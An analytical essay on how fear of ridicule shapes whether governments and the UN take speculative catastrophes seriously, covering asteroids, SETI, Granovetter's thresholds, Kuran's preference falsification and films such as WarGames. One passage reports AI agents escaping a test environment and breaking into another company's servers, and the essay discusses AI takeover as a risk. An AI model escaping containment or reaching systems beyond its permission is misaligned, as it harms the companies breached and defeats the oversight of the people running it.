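# The giggle factor and how speculative catastrophic risks win intergovernmental attention

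## What counts as a speculative catastrophe and as intergovernmental attention

The giggle factor is the damage to reputation that an official expects from appearing to take a risk seriously when others find it laughable. Astronomers and congressional staff in the United States used the phrase in the 1990s while trying to interest their government in asteroids. It most affects speculative catastrophic risks, which are possible global disasters that have not happened in recorded history, so people can only infer how likely they are. Some of these risks have nonetheless won intergovernmental attention, meaning time and formal action from bodies made up of states, ranging from a mention in a speech to a treaty obligation.

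In early 1992 astronomers and weapons scientists met at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, to discuss how to stop an asteroid heading for Earth. The press mocked them. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* headline that read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" In early 2024 delegates to a subcommittee of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) met in Vienna and discussed the same hazard as item 10 of their agenda. Nine states spoke on it, including China, Russia and the United States, according to the *Draft report* (COPUOS, 2024).

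Estimates of the danger had, if anything, come down in between. In 1998 Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who had attended the Los Alamos meeting, put the chance of an impact by a body more than a kilometre across at about one in a thousand per century. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003), a paper for the OECD, put it at 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

Other improbable disasters have fared differently. Grey goo, an imagined disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world, has no UN body. Intergovernmental meetings hardly discussed a takeover by artificial intelligence before 2023, but in September 2026 the UN Security Council discussed loss of control over AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister there compared the technology to HAL 9000, the runaway computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.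 The usual explanation for why some of these risks get a UN body while others are ridiculed is that evidence, authority and dramatic events overcome ridicule. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until the terms are defined.

### Recorded, inferred and disputed disasters

Pandemics are rare, but an official who wants to prepare for one can point to past death tolls and to the smaller outbreaks in between, such as SARS, the 2009 swine influenza and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of more than two million deaths from COVID-19 by early 2021. An ordinary pandemic is therefore not a speculative risk, though one that killed most of humanity would be. Ordinary pandemics are still a useful comparison, because governments that neglect a harm that has struck many times cannot use lack of precedent as an excuse.

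Nobody has witnessed a large asteroid impact, but the physics is well understood. Scientists base their estimates on several kinds of observation, which they check against each other. They used rocks brought back by Apollo astronauts to date different parts of the Moon's surface. Dividing the number of craters on each part by its age gives the rate at which objects hit the Earth and Moon. Astronomers also use telescopes to count near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. Chapman notes that the sizes of incoming objects follow a power law with no upper cut-off, so large impacts belong to the same continuous series as the fireballs people see every year. His figures for the OECD are as follows.

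| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Chance this century | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 30 m | 2 | 40% | explosion in the stratosphere; fires and felled trees within 10 km |
| over 100 m | 80 | 1% | devastation of a region |
| over 300 m | 2,000 | 0.2% | destruction of an area the size of a small nation, or an unprecedented tsunami |
| over 1 km | 80,000 | 0.02% | destruction of a region or ocean rim, possibly a worldwide climate shock |
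| over 3 km | 1.5 million | under 1 in 50,000 | collapse of civilisation, with most people dying in the aftermath |

Numbers of this sort let an official compare a disaster no one has seen with familiar ones. One chance in 50,000 per century is one in five million per year, which, with a billion deaths at stake, averages about 200 deaths a year. Chapman likewise judges the annualised toll comparable to that of earthquakes or airline crashes. He warns that estimates of tsunami height could be off by a factor of ten either way, and his own estimate for kilometre-sized bodies fell fivefold in five years. These uncertainties concern how often impacts happen and how much harm they do; no astronomer doubts that a large rock can hit the Earth.

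Experts disagree about whether grey goo and AI takeover are possible at all. For grey goo, the dispute is whether a machine could copy itself out of ordinary matter, in the open, without running short of energy or parts. For AI takeover, it is whether AI systems would come to pursue aims against those of the people who run them, and whether those people would fail to stop them. Because experts disagree on the mechanism, they also disagree on what counts as a smaller instance of it. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Business Times, describes how AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who accepts the mechanism would see this as a small instance of the kind of event that ends in takeover, while someone who rejects it would see a serious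 security failure that is not evidence of anything larger.

Disasters with a disputed mechanism are the hardest for officials to act on, for reasons that have little to do with probability. An official seldom checks the physics herself and relies on experts who do. When they agree, as they do about asteroids, she can cite them and hardly needs to use her own judgement. When they disagree, any expert she cites will have a colleague of similar standing who calls the idea fantasy, so she risks her own reputation. She also cannot promise a result, as she could with a telescope survey. By 2003, Chapman writes, astronomers had found more than half of the large near-Earth asteroids and established that none of those would hit Earth this century. No comparable search would rule out a catastrophe from AI. And she has a respectable reason to refuse to act. As the White House science adviser, Michael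 Kratsios, told the Security Council in 2026, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand."

These categories describe what people know at a given time, and a risk can move from one to another. Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and many palaeontologists resisted. As late as 1988, the organisers of a scientific conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper about the modern impact hazard. Around 1991, geologists recognised that the buried crater at Chicxulub, in Mexico, was from that impact. A disputed mechanism is therefore not a sign that a risk is imaginary. It is not a sign that the risk is real either, because most disputed mechanisms have no such evidence to be found.

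### A ladder of attention

States can attend to a risk more or less formally. The rungs below run from the easiest to reach to the hardest.

1. **A mention in a speech.** A minister or head of government raises the risk, and nobody has to reply.
2. **A debate in a formal meeting.** States speak on the subject in turn and on the record, under an agenda that the body has adopted. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) counts the meeting that Britain convened in July 2023 as the Security Council's first formal one on AI, and an American one in December 2024 as the second. "Arria-formula" meetings, which members of the Council host informally, fall short of this rung. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and hate speech in December 2023.
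3. **A standing agenda item.** The subject comes back session after session without anyone having to argue for it again. Near-Earth objects have this in the UN's space subcommittee. AI did not have it in the Security Council in September 2025, when, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows, members debated it under the catch-all heading "maintenance of international peace and security".
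4. **A dedicated body.** Asteroids have two, which COPUOS set up, as the Global Challenges Foundation explains: the International Asteroid Warning Network, concerned with finding objects and assessing the risk, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies prepare a joint response to a threatened impact. The latter group's chair, in SMPAG (2025), counted 19 members and 7 observer organisations.
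5. **A binding duty.** A treaty obliges states to do something or to stop doing it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the standard example. No treaty obliges a state to look for asteroids.

A risk need not climb these rungs in order. AI has no standing item in the Security Council, but the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on it in 2025. (The panel covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so it is a weaker example of the fourth rung than the asteroid groups are.) The rank of the body also matters. A single Security Council debate draws foreign ministers, whereas a standing item in a technical subcommittee may get part of an afternoon. At the subcommittee's 2026 session, the chair hoped to finish space weather, open and close the discussion of near-Earth objects, and start another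 topic in one sitting, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Scientific and Technical Subcommittee*.

Attention is also different from agreement. At the Security Council's meeting of September 2026, the British foreign secretary said that the AI executives who had come to warn the Council were right, while Kratsios opposed any new structure of global governance. Both governments were giving the risk attention. Attention also often fails to produce effective action. School shootings in the United States, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, capture the agenda but seldom change policy, and many laws that follow a disaster only send more money to existing programmes. Sometimes states are unwilling to commit even money. A report to the space subcommittee, available from the Secure World Foundation (2014), records their agreement that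 the recommendations behind the two asteroid groups should be implemented at "no cost".

Action on a risk sometimes comes before intergovernmental attention. The asteroid survey, which Chapman described as only "loosely coordinated", had found more than half of the large objects by 2003, a decade before either asteroid group existed. A low place on the ladder is therefore poor evidence that nobody is dealing with a risk.

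### How an item gets onto a UN agenda

Delegates, who speak for their governments, do most of the talking in these bodies. Secretariats, the permanent staff such as the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, coordinate the work. Expert groups report to the delegates, and outside experts speak by invitation.

Getting an item before the General Assembly is formally easy. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, the Secretary-General draws up a provisional agenda at least sixty days before a regular session and must include every item that any member state proposes. The state attaches an explanatory memorandum. Members can request further items until thirty days before the opening. After that, an item must be important and urgent, and a majority must vote for it. A General Committee, made up of the Assembly's president, its twenty-one vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees,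 then reports on the list. The Assembly approves the agenda and can strike an item by majority vote.

Much of what the Security Council discusses depends on which state holds its presidency, which rotates monthly. Security Council Report noted beforehand that South Korea planned the AI debate of September 2025 as the signature event of its presidency. South Korea's ambassador enclosed a concept paper for the debate in a letter dated six days before the meeting, according to the transcript in United Nations (2025).

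Any of the UN's 193 members could propose grey goo for the General Assembly's agenda. The other members might vote it off, but the main obstacle is first finding a government willing to sign the memorandum. Fear of looking foolish makes governments less willing to do so.

### Evidence, authority and focusing events

Evidence means the observations, measurements and calculations that bear on whether a disaster can happen and how likely it is. For a recorded harm, it can include a count of the harm itself, such as cases and deaths. For an unrecorded harm, it can only concern causes, traces or smaller events of the same kind, so a sceptic can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. There is very little room to do this when craters are the evidence for asteroid impacts, but a good deal when the behaviour of today's AI systems is the evidence for a future AI catastrophe.

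Authority is the standing that makes officials accept a speaker's judgement on a matter they cannot check themselves. It can come from scientific distinction, public office, or having built the technology. A speaker with authority can still be wrong, and can have authority with one audience but not another.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful or alarming event that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 and used it loosely, so that it took in a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience as well as a disaster. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed it in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, and in a later paper Birkland argued outright that Kingdon's version was too broad. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues (Birkland is one of them) quote in full, sets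 these conditions for what he calls a *potential* focusing event:

- it is "sudden";
- it is also "relatively rare";
- it "can be reasonably defined as harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms";
- it inflicts or suggests harms, and these "are or could be concentrated on a definable geographical area or community of interest";
- finally, it "is known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously".

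The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will draw attention, and many disasters draw little. An event's effect depends partly on who mobilises afterwards. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event raises it.

The criteria for a focusing event exclude some cases that most people would include. Birkland and his co-authors conclude that COVID-19 does not meet them because experts had expected a pandemic, it developed over weeks and months, and it was not confined to one place. It still took over the agenda of the US Congress. They acknowledge that the line is blurred, since case counts that rise fast enough, as in 2009 and 2014, can affect governments much as a sudden shock does. Even so, a risk can evidently win attention without a focusing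 event in the strict sense.

Speculative catastrophes fit the definition less easily. A global disaster is not concentrated in one place, and the worst would leave no delegates alive to respond. The event that focuses attention therefore has to be a smaller one that stands in for the disaster, such as an explosion in the upper atmosphere, a near miss, a mistaken forecast, or an AI agent getting into another company's servers. Birkland's wording allows for this, because an event need only reveal the possibility of future harm. But someone still has to persuade officials that the small event and the large disaster are the same kind of event, which takes either evidence or enough authority to be believed without it. Where an event seems to have overcome ridicule on its own, someone may already have persuaded officials of that connection.

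## How fear of ridicule keeps officials silent

A government that wants the UN to discuss a speculative catastrophe needs an official to propose the discussion, and that official has good reason to hope someone else does it first. The argument that fear of ridicule keeps her silent has four steps.

1. **The risk resembles fiction.** Most people met killer asteroids and rebellious machines in films long before anyone briefed them on the subject, so a joke comes to mind before a question does.
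2. **The speaker bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit.** The first official to raise the risk gets the mocking headline. If her warning leads to better protection, the colleagues who kept quiet are protected too. High rank does not remove the cost, as the mockery of Vice President Dan Quayle over asteroids showed.
3. **So officials who worry in private say nothing.** Each of them waits for company.
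4. **Other people take the silence as evidence.** A minister who wonders whether the risk is serious notices that none of her colleagues has mentioned it, and supposes that they looked into it and found nothing.

The second step applies to any cause with shared benefits, from clean air to street lighting. Ridicule adds a penalty that shrinks as more people speak up. An official who warns of an asteroid alone is laughed at, but if nine others join her, the warning is treated as a policy position. Her decision therefore depends on how many others have already spoken, so the outcome can be hard to predict from the officials' opinions alone.

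### Ten officials

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled decisions of this kind by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main illustration was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. By the same reasoning, an official's chance of being mocked for speaking up falls as more officials do so.

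Suppose ten officials are privately worried about some risk, and each will speak once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The official with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the official with threshold 1 to speak, and those two are enough for the official with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have spoken.

If one official is slightly more cautious, so that her threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first official still speaks, but the other nine stay silent because each needs at least two others to speak first. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

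To see why, let *F(n)* be the number of officials whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* officials have spoken by the end of one round, *F(n)* will have spoken by the end of the next, so no more officials speak once *F(n)* = *n*.

| Officials who have spoken (*n*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F(n)* with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... | 10 | 10 |
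| *F(n)* with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | ... | 10 | 10 |

The more cautious group stops at one speaker, because *F*(1) = 1, but it would also be stable at ten. If anything induces a second official to speak, the remaining eight follow. A trivial event could therefore appear to have converted a whole government when it had directly changed the behaviour of only one person.

Anyone who saw only the outcomes would misjudge both groups. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching one demented troublemaker, although the two crowds were almost identical. A reporter covering the ten officials would likewise conclude either that the government was alert to the danger or that it had one eccentric official and nine sensible ones.

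A group can stay completely silent even when everyone in it is eager to speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of one. Each person would gladly go second, but nobody goes first, so nothing happens. Their average threshold is far lower than that of the ten officials who all spoke.

This result could depend on everyone following their threshold exactly, which real people don't do, so Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. They drew groups of 100 at random from a population with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a spread that made the outcome especially sensitive to who was in the group. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everybody ended up taking part in about a quarter of the groups,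 and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, all the groups reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and closed the gap between the number taking part and the next person's threshold.

Randomness helped groups of ten much less. After 100 rounds, the share of members taking part still varied between groups with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when nobody deviated. The example of ten officials is therefore still a fair illustration of a cabinet or small committee, but a poorer one of an assembly of 193 states. Delegates probably deviate less than the simulated people, though, because they speak on instructions from their capitals.

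A more serious weakness is that, in the model, each person who speaks up reassures the others equally. But an official might well be less willing to raise a risk after a notorious crank has done so.

### Saying one thing and thinking another

Thresholds describe when people speak, but not what they think until then. The economist Timur Kuran addressed this question to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) recounts that a September 1977 CIA study found the Shah of Iran secure, sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means expressing a different preference in public from the one you would express in a secret ballot.

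In his model a person with private preference *x* chooses a public preference *y* so as to maximise

*V* = *R(y)* + *N(y | x)*

where *R* is the value of the reputation that *y* brings and *N* is the value of integrity, which falls as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula has no term for the good that would come of changing the government. Kuran leaves it out because one person's voice has almost no influence on the outcome, so people decide on the basis of what they personally gain and lose. This is the second step of the argument about ridicule, in algebra.

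The integrity term in Kuran's model suggests why officials are particularly easy to silence about speculative risks. In the model, people with strong private convictions hold out longest against social pressure, because misrepresenting their views troubles them most. An official who was certain that a catastrophe was coming would find silence very hard to bear, but one who puts the chance at 2 per cent and thinks somebody should probably look into it loses little by keeping quiet. Most officials who worry about a speculative risk are presumably closer to the second, so a little mockery is enough to keep them from speaking.

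Kuran's account also gives a reason for the fourth step, in which silence misleads. People who conceal their discontent hide it from each other as well as from the government. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989 and argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In one worked example from the 1989 paper, a fifth of the population privately wants change as strongly as possible, yet everyone publicly supports the government. That support collapses only if people come to expect more than 15 per cent to side with the opposition.

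Officials differ in two important ways from the citizens in Kuran's theory of revolutions. The citizens have negligible influence, but a foreign minister whose country holds the presidency of the Security Council can schedule a debate herself, which gives her a reason to speak that is not in the formula. She is also mainly concealing a belief about the world rather than a preference, although the belief usually comes with a preference that her government do something about it.

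### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) used radio telescopes to listen for signals from other civilisations. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave it his Golden Fleece award, which he handed out for what he considered wasteful public spending. The programme was still attracting jokes in 1992, when Veggeberg's *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reported that congressional staff said its problem was the "giggle factor". The staff explained that representatives could easily get their names into print by linking the programme with little green men and flying saucers.

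On 29 April 1992 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee told the House that the Associated Press had described NASA's programme as a search for space aliens, and he called it a "ridiculous luxury". The House voted for his amendment to remove the $13.5 million proposed for the following year. NASA nevertheless began a ten-year search that October. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada then told the head of NASA, Daniel Goldin, at a budget hearing that something in his budget "doesn't pass the smell test". According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, Goldin knew little about the programme and wished somebody had warned him. Bryan's 1993 amendment ended the search, which had cost roughly $10 million a year.

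The effect of ridicule is easier to isolate in SETI's cancellation than in most political defeats. The programme took about a tenth of one per cent of NASA's $15 billion budget, so cancelling it freed almost no money. Despite its small budget, Congress singled it out for attack almost every year, Veggeberg notes. Scientists, including NASA's own, supported the programme, but jokes about it needed no explanation.

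Other explanations are possible. Duncan also cited the country's "financial straits" in the same speech, and NASA Watch, in *SETI's Echo Chamber*, attributes the end of congressional support to limited budgets and other priorities. A small programme is also convenient to cut because it has few contractors and voters to defend it. The staff's testimony is valuable because they were describing their own employers' behaviour. SETI's supporters are less reliable on this point, since ridicule is a flattering explanation for a defeat. Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, which argues for reviving the programme, puts the giggle factor first among several likely reasons why NASA leaves SETI out of its research on life elsewhere, but says the reasons are not completely clear.

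People inside NASA later avoided the word SETI. A shortage of money does not explain this, because using the word required no funding. They may have been embarrassed, or simply cautious around senators who controlled the agency's budget and had shown their low opinion of the subject. Either way, they expected that being associated with it would harm them.

The SETI case also shows that politicians can gain from mockery, which neither model includes. Granovetter's bystanders merely fail to join in, but a congressman who laughs at a search for aliens gets his name in the newspapers without hurting his own district. A supporter therefore has to reckon with colleagues who are actively looking for a target.

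The SETI case is only a partial test of the four steps. It shows politicians attacking a programme in public, but not how many of their colleagues privately approved and kept quiet. SETI also offered a possible discovery rather than a warning of disaster, and nobody would have blamed Congress for missing a discovery. An official who ignores a warning of disaster may have to answer for it later, which ought to make her more willing to speak. But this pressure is weak when the disaster is unlikely to happen during her career, and absent when nobody would survive to hold an inquiry.

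### Other reasons for saying nothing

An official's silence is compatible with several states of mind, and advocates of a neglected risk tend to assume the one that suits them.

| Explanation | What the official thinks in private | What would get her to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Giggle factor | The risk deserves attention | Respected colleagues speaking first |
| Honest disbelief | The disaster is impossible, or as good as impossible | Better evidence or arguments |
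| Low priority | The risk is real, but other problems matter more | More time or money |
| Discounting of rare events | She treats a small chance as no chance | A vivid or recent example |
| Refusal by a gatekeeper | She may be worried, but has no route to the agenda | Acceptance by a central organisation |

Honest disbelief in SETI's prospects is easy to find. Freethought Blogs' *The SETI boondoggle* (2013) argues that another civilisation might well be a thousand light years away, so that a signal and its reply would take longer than any human culture has lasted. On that view, the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak is optimistic to expect success within a few decades. *The SETI boondoggle* accepts that science sometimes needs speculative searches but still doubts this one. Someone who reasons this way would express the same doubt in a secret ballot.

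Unlike honest sceptics, people who discount rare events have not reached a view about them. They have never experienced the event, and a chance of one in 5,000 feels like zero. One way to tell this habit from fear of ridicule is that it applies to dull dangers as much as to comic ones. If officials neglect a severe solar storm as thoroughly as an alien invasion, fear of ridicule does not explain the neglect.

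Gatekeepers are organisations or officials whose acceptance or refusal decides whether an issue reaches a wider agenda. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has studied why they turn issues away. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she compared two weapons that campaigners had stigmatised, landmines and blinding lasers, with two they had largely left alone, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. She concluded that the choices of the best-connected organisations in the field were an important influence. Her summary of the article, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle* (2011), stresses that it matters which organisations take up an issue. The later history of autonomous weapons supports her conclusion. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, other advocacy groups virtually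 ignored calls for a ban from 2004 until Human Rights Watch adopted the cause in 2012.

Carpenter and her colleagues then asked the gatekeepers' own staff. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) they ran focus groups with people who work on human security, a field that covers threats to individuals as well as to states. The participants mentioned five sets of factors:

- the qualities of the person promoting the issue;
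- the qualities of the organisation that might adopt it;
- the wider political context;
- the issue itself;
- relations between organisations in the network.

When they discussed particular candidate issues, they cited the issue itself and relations within the network much more consistently. The study also found that these relations help shape how people perceive an issue. If so, whether a risk seems ridiculous depends partly on who promotes it, and a proposal that would sound absurd from a stranger may sound sensible from a partner organisation.

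Gatekeepers can refuse an issue even when it doesn't resemble a film plot. The campaign against infant male circumcision, for example, has had little support from the human rights movement, according to a summary of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) on the blog Duck of Minerva. Nobody disputes that circumcision happens, so the movement's reluctance cannot come from doubt about a far-fetched scenario. In other cases fear of ridicule affects vetting, because the staff of a central organisation also have reputations to protect and may reject a risk to avoid being laughed at. Focus groups are not well suited to detecting this, because people speaking in front of their peers will more readily call an issue a poor fit for their mandate than admit that they feared ridicule.

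### Looking for the gap

The most useful evidence would be a difference between what the same officials say in private and in public. Officials who don't believe in a risk dismiss it in both settings, and those with more urgent problems will usually say so openly. Only the giggle factor and the gatekeepers keep worried officials silent.

Researchers can look for a difference between officials' private and public views without asking anyone to admit to one. In a list experiment, they give half of a sample four statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "my government should prepare for a takeover by AI". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 per cent accept the sensitive statement. The method needs a large sample, which is hard to get when the population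 is a few hundred diplomats. Researchers can instead use private letters and internal memoranda, though these usually become public decades later.

Even a clear gap between officials' private concern and their public statements would not prove that fear of ridicule kept them silent, since a worried official may be following her minister's orders. Researchers would need to compare risks that are similar in probability and harm but differ in how comical they sound, or test whether officials discuss the same risk more freely when it has a duller name.

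Recollections after the event are much weaker evidence, because once a subject becomes respectable, officials look better if they say they had worried about it all along. Kuran describes supporters of the Shah going over to Khomeini as Khomeini's victory began to look likely. Officials who would once have hidden their worries about a risk may likewise hide their doubts when they take it up after it becomes fashionable.

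All this evidence would be useful because the mechanism has been developed in more detail than it has been tested. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test. Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions surprised people, which is consistent with hidden preferences but also with people rapidly changing their minds.

### Ridicule as a filter

Perhaps officials are right to laugh. They hear far more warnings than they could investigate, most of them false, and laughing lets them dismiss a bad one in seconds. Ridicule may also favor warnings with better evidence, since a scientist with strong evidence will put up with mockery for longer than one with a hunch. On this view, the giggle factor filters warnings with little effort, and removing it would fill the agenda with nonsense.

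The usual objection to ridicule is that it filters ideas by their resemblance to fiction, when it should filter them by probability. Science Musings' *The progress of science is worth a few giggles* makes this point through a satire in which a journal returns three papers to a patent clerk, evidently Einstein, thanking him for the entertainment and praising their high giggle factor. The satire is funny, but its argument is weak, because a journal that laughed at every amateur who claimed to have overturned physics would nearly always be right.

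Asteroids support the reply better. Mockery of the risk died down while estimates of the danger were falling, so it evidently did not depend on how probable an impact was.

A warning's resemblance to science fiction is some evidence that it is false, because most of what happens in science fiction never happens in reality. Suppose there are 1,000 warnings, two of them genuine, and ridicule eliminates 95 per cent of the false ones and half of the genuine ones. About 51 warnings remain, one of them genuine. An official who investigates one of these has a one-in-51 chance of finding a real danger, up from one in 500, and this filtering requires no resources. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how even a crude filter can be better than none.

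Fear of ridicule suppresses some genuine warnings along with the false ones. For most subjects this loss is tolerable, because a real problem causes visible harm and its advocates return with evidence. A catastrophe that has never happened may not give them another chance, and missing one warning could outweigh all the hours saved on false ones. The argument that ridicule is a useful filter is therefore strongest for harms that start small and weakest for speculative catastrophes.

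The claim that mockery selects for good evidence is also doubtful. Mockery does the most harm to people with a reputation to protect, so a respected official with a moderate worry drops the subject early, while a crank with nothing to lose keeps raising it. The subject then looks more ridiculous than it is because of the people still discussing it.

Officials don't have to take every alarm seriously. When someone can estimate a risk's probability, as with asteroids, that estimate is a better guide than whether the risk sounds ridiculous. When the mechanism is disputed, an official who distrusts her sense of what is ridiculous has to rely on her judgement of the people raising the alarm.

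## What films and fiction have done to officials' attention

A danger that resembles a film plot is easy to laugh at, but people also credit films and novels with alerting presidents to dangers their staff had neglected. If those accounts are true, fiction can undo some of the damage it does. Fiction probably matters more for speculative catastrophes than for ordinary problems, because people judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily. Human history offers few examples of the world ending, as the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, so experts and citizens alike borrow from films.

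Five stories about particular officials come up repeatedly. The evidence that an official saw the film or read the book is often better than the evidence that it changed a decision, so the table has a separate grade for each. Records from the time get the highest grade, followed by participants' later accounts and then press anecdotes.

| Work | Official | Evidence of exposure | Evidence of an effect on policy |
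|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* (1983) | Ronald Reagan | Later accounts | Later accounts; records from the time fit them but mention no film |
| *The Day After* (1983) | Ronald Reagan | Record from the time | Record from the time, showing no change |
| *The Cobra Event* (1997) | Bill Clinton | Press anecdote | Press anecdote |
| *Contagion* (2011) | Matt Hancock | Participant's later account | Participant's later account |
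| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) | Joe Biden | Aide's later account | Aide's remark, claiming only added worry |

### WarGames and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager uses his home computer to break into the network of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, as MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* recounts.

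Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) writes that Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan traces a series of memos and studies from that exchange to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed fifteen months later. It set policy for protecting the government's telecommunications and computers.

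The War Zone goes further and overstates the film's influence, claiming that the government's serious interest in cybersecurity was largely born out of it. The government had had a policy on part of the problem since 1977, when it issued a directive on protecting telecommunications. In late August 1983, Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff convened a small group to rewrite that directive. A CIA cover note attached to the group's September draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes the group's first two meetings.

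The same note still gives Kaplan's account some support. Its writer warned a superior that including "automated information systems", meaning computers, significantly changed the scope of the old policy. The film was about computers, and the group first met less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Nobody mentioned a film in the note or the draft, but that proves little because officials would hardly cite one in a directive.

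A later version of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* gave other reasons, pointing out that telephone and computer systems were merging and that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could exploit both. Events also strengthened the case for a policy. In the summer of 1983 the FBI identified the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into a computer at Los Alamos. In April 1984 a House subcommittee called for new federal guidance on computer security, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, later testified. Reagan signed the White House's final text (1984) that September.

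Two days after his question, Reagan held a National Security Council meeting on the security of nuclear installations, but *WarGames* may not have prompted it, despite the timing. In his *Diary Entry* for the day of the meeting, Reagan (1983) linked the subject to a congressman, John Dingell, who had "been trying for headlines" on it.

The warning was also older than the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about the vulnerability of networked computers since 1967, and Kaplan recounts in his book *Dark Territory* that the screenwriters had consulted him. The film brought that warning to the president's attention sixteen years after Ware began giving it.

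On this evidence, the film probably led Reagan to ask a question, and the question probably hastened or widened a revision that other pressures might have produced anyway. The question may have helped because it changed who risked looking foolish. A general who warned the president unprompted about a boy with a home computer would have risked his reputation, but Vessey was only answering his commander-in-chief. Reagan took the risk himself, and he seems to have minded ridicule less than most. Three months earlier he had proposed laser weapons to shoot down Soviet missiles, and Kaplan notes that many people thought the idea nutty. Reagan's question also concerned existing machines, so Vessey could find the answer.

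### The Day After

*The Day After*, a television film, showed a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas. It often gets some credit for Reagan's later turn to arms control and for the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. This case is the best documented of the five because Reagan wrote about the film in his diary.

Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy. By 18 November, he was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planning to "take it over" as an argument for continuing what his government was doing. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast,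 which about 100 million Americans watched.

Reagan had been thinking about nuclear war long before this. He flew on the airborne command post in November 1981 and took what the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* calls an accelerated course in command and control. He had also requested a briefing on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He received it two years later, on 18 November 1983, the day he called the film propaganda, and found it "most sobering". In the same diary entry he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them, and that he and Shultz had discussed setting up channels to do so.

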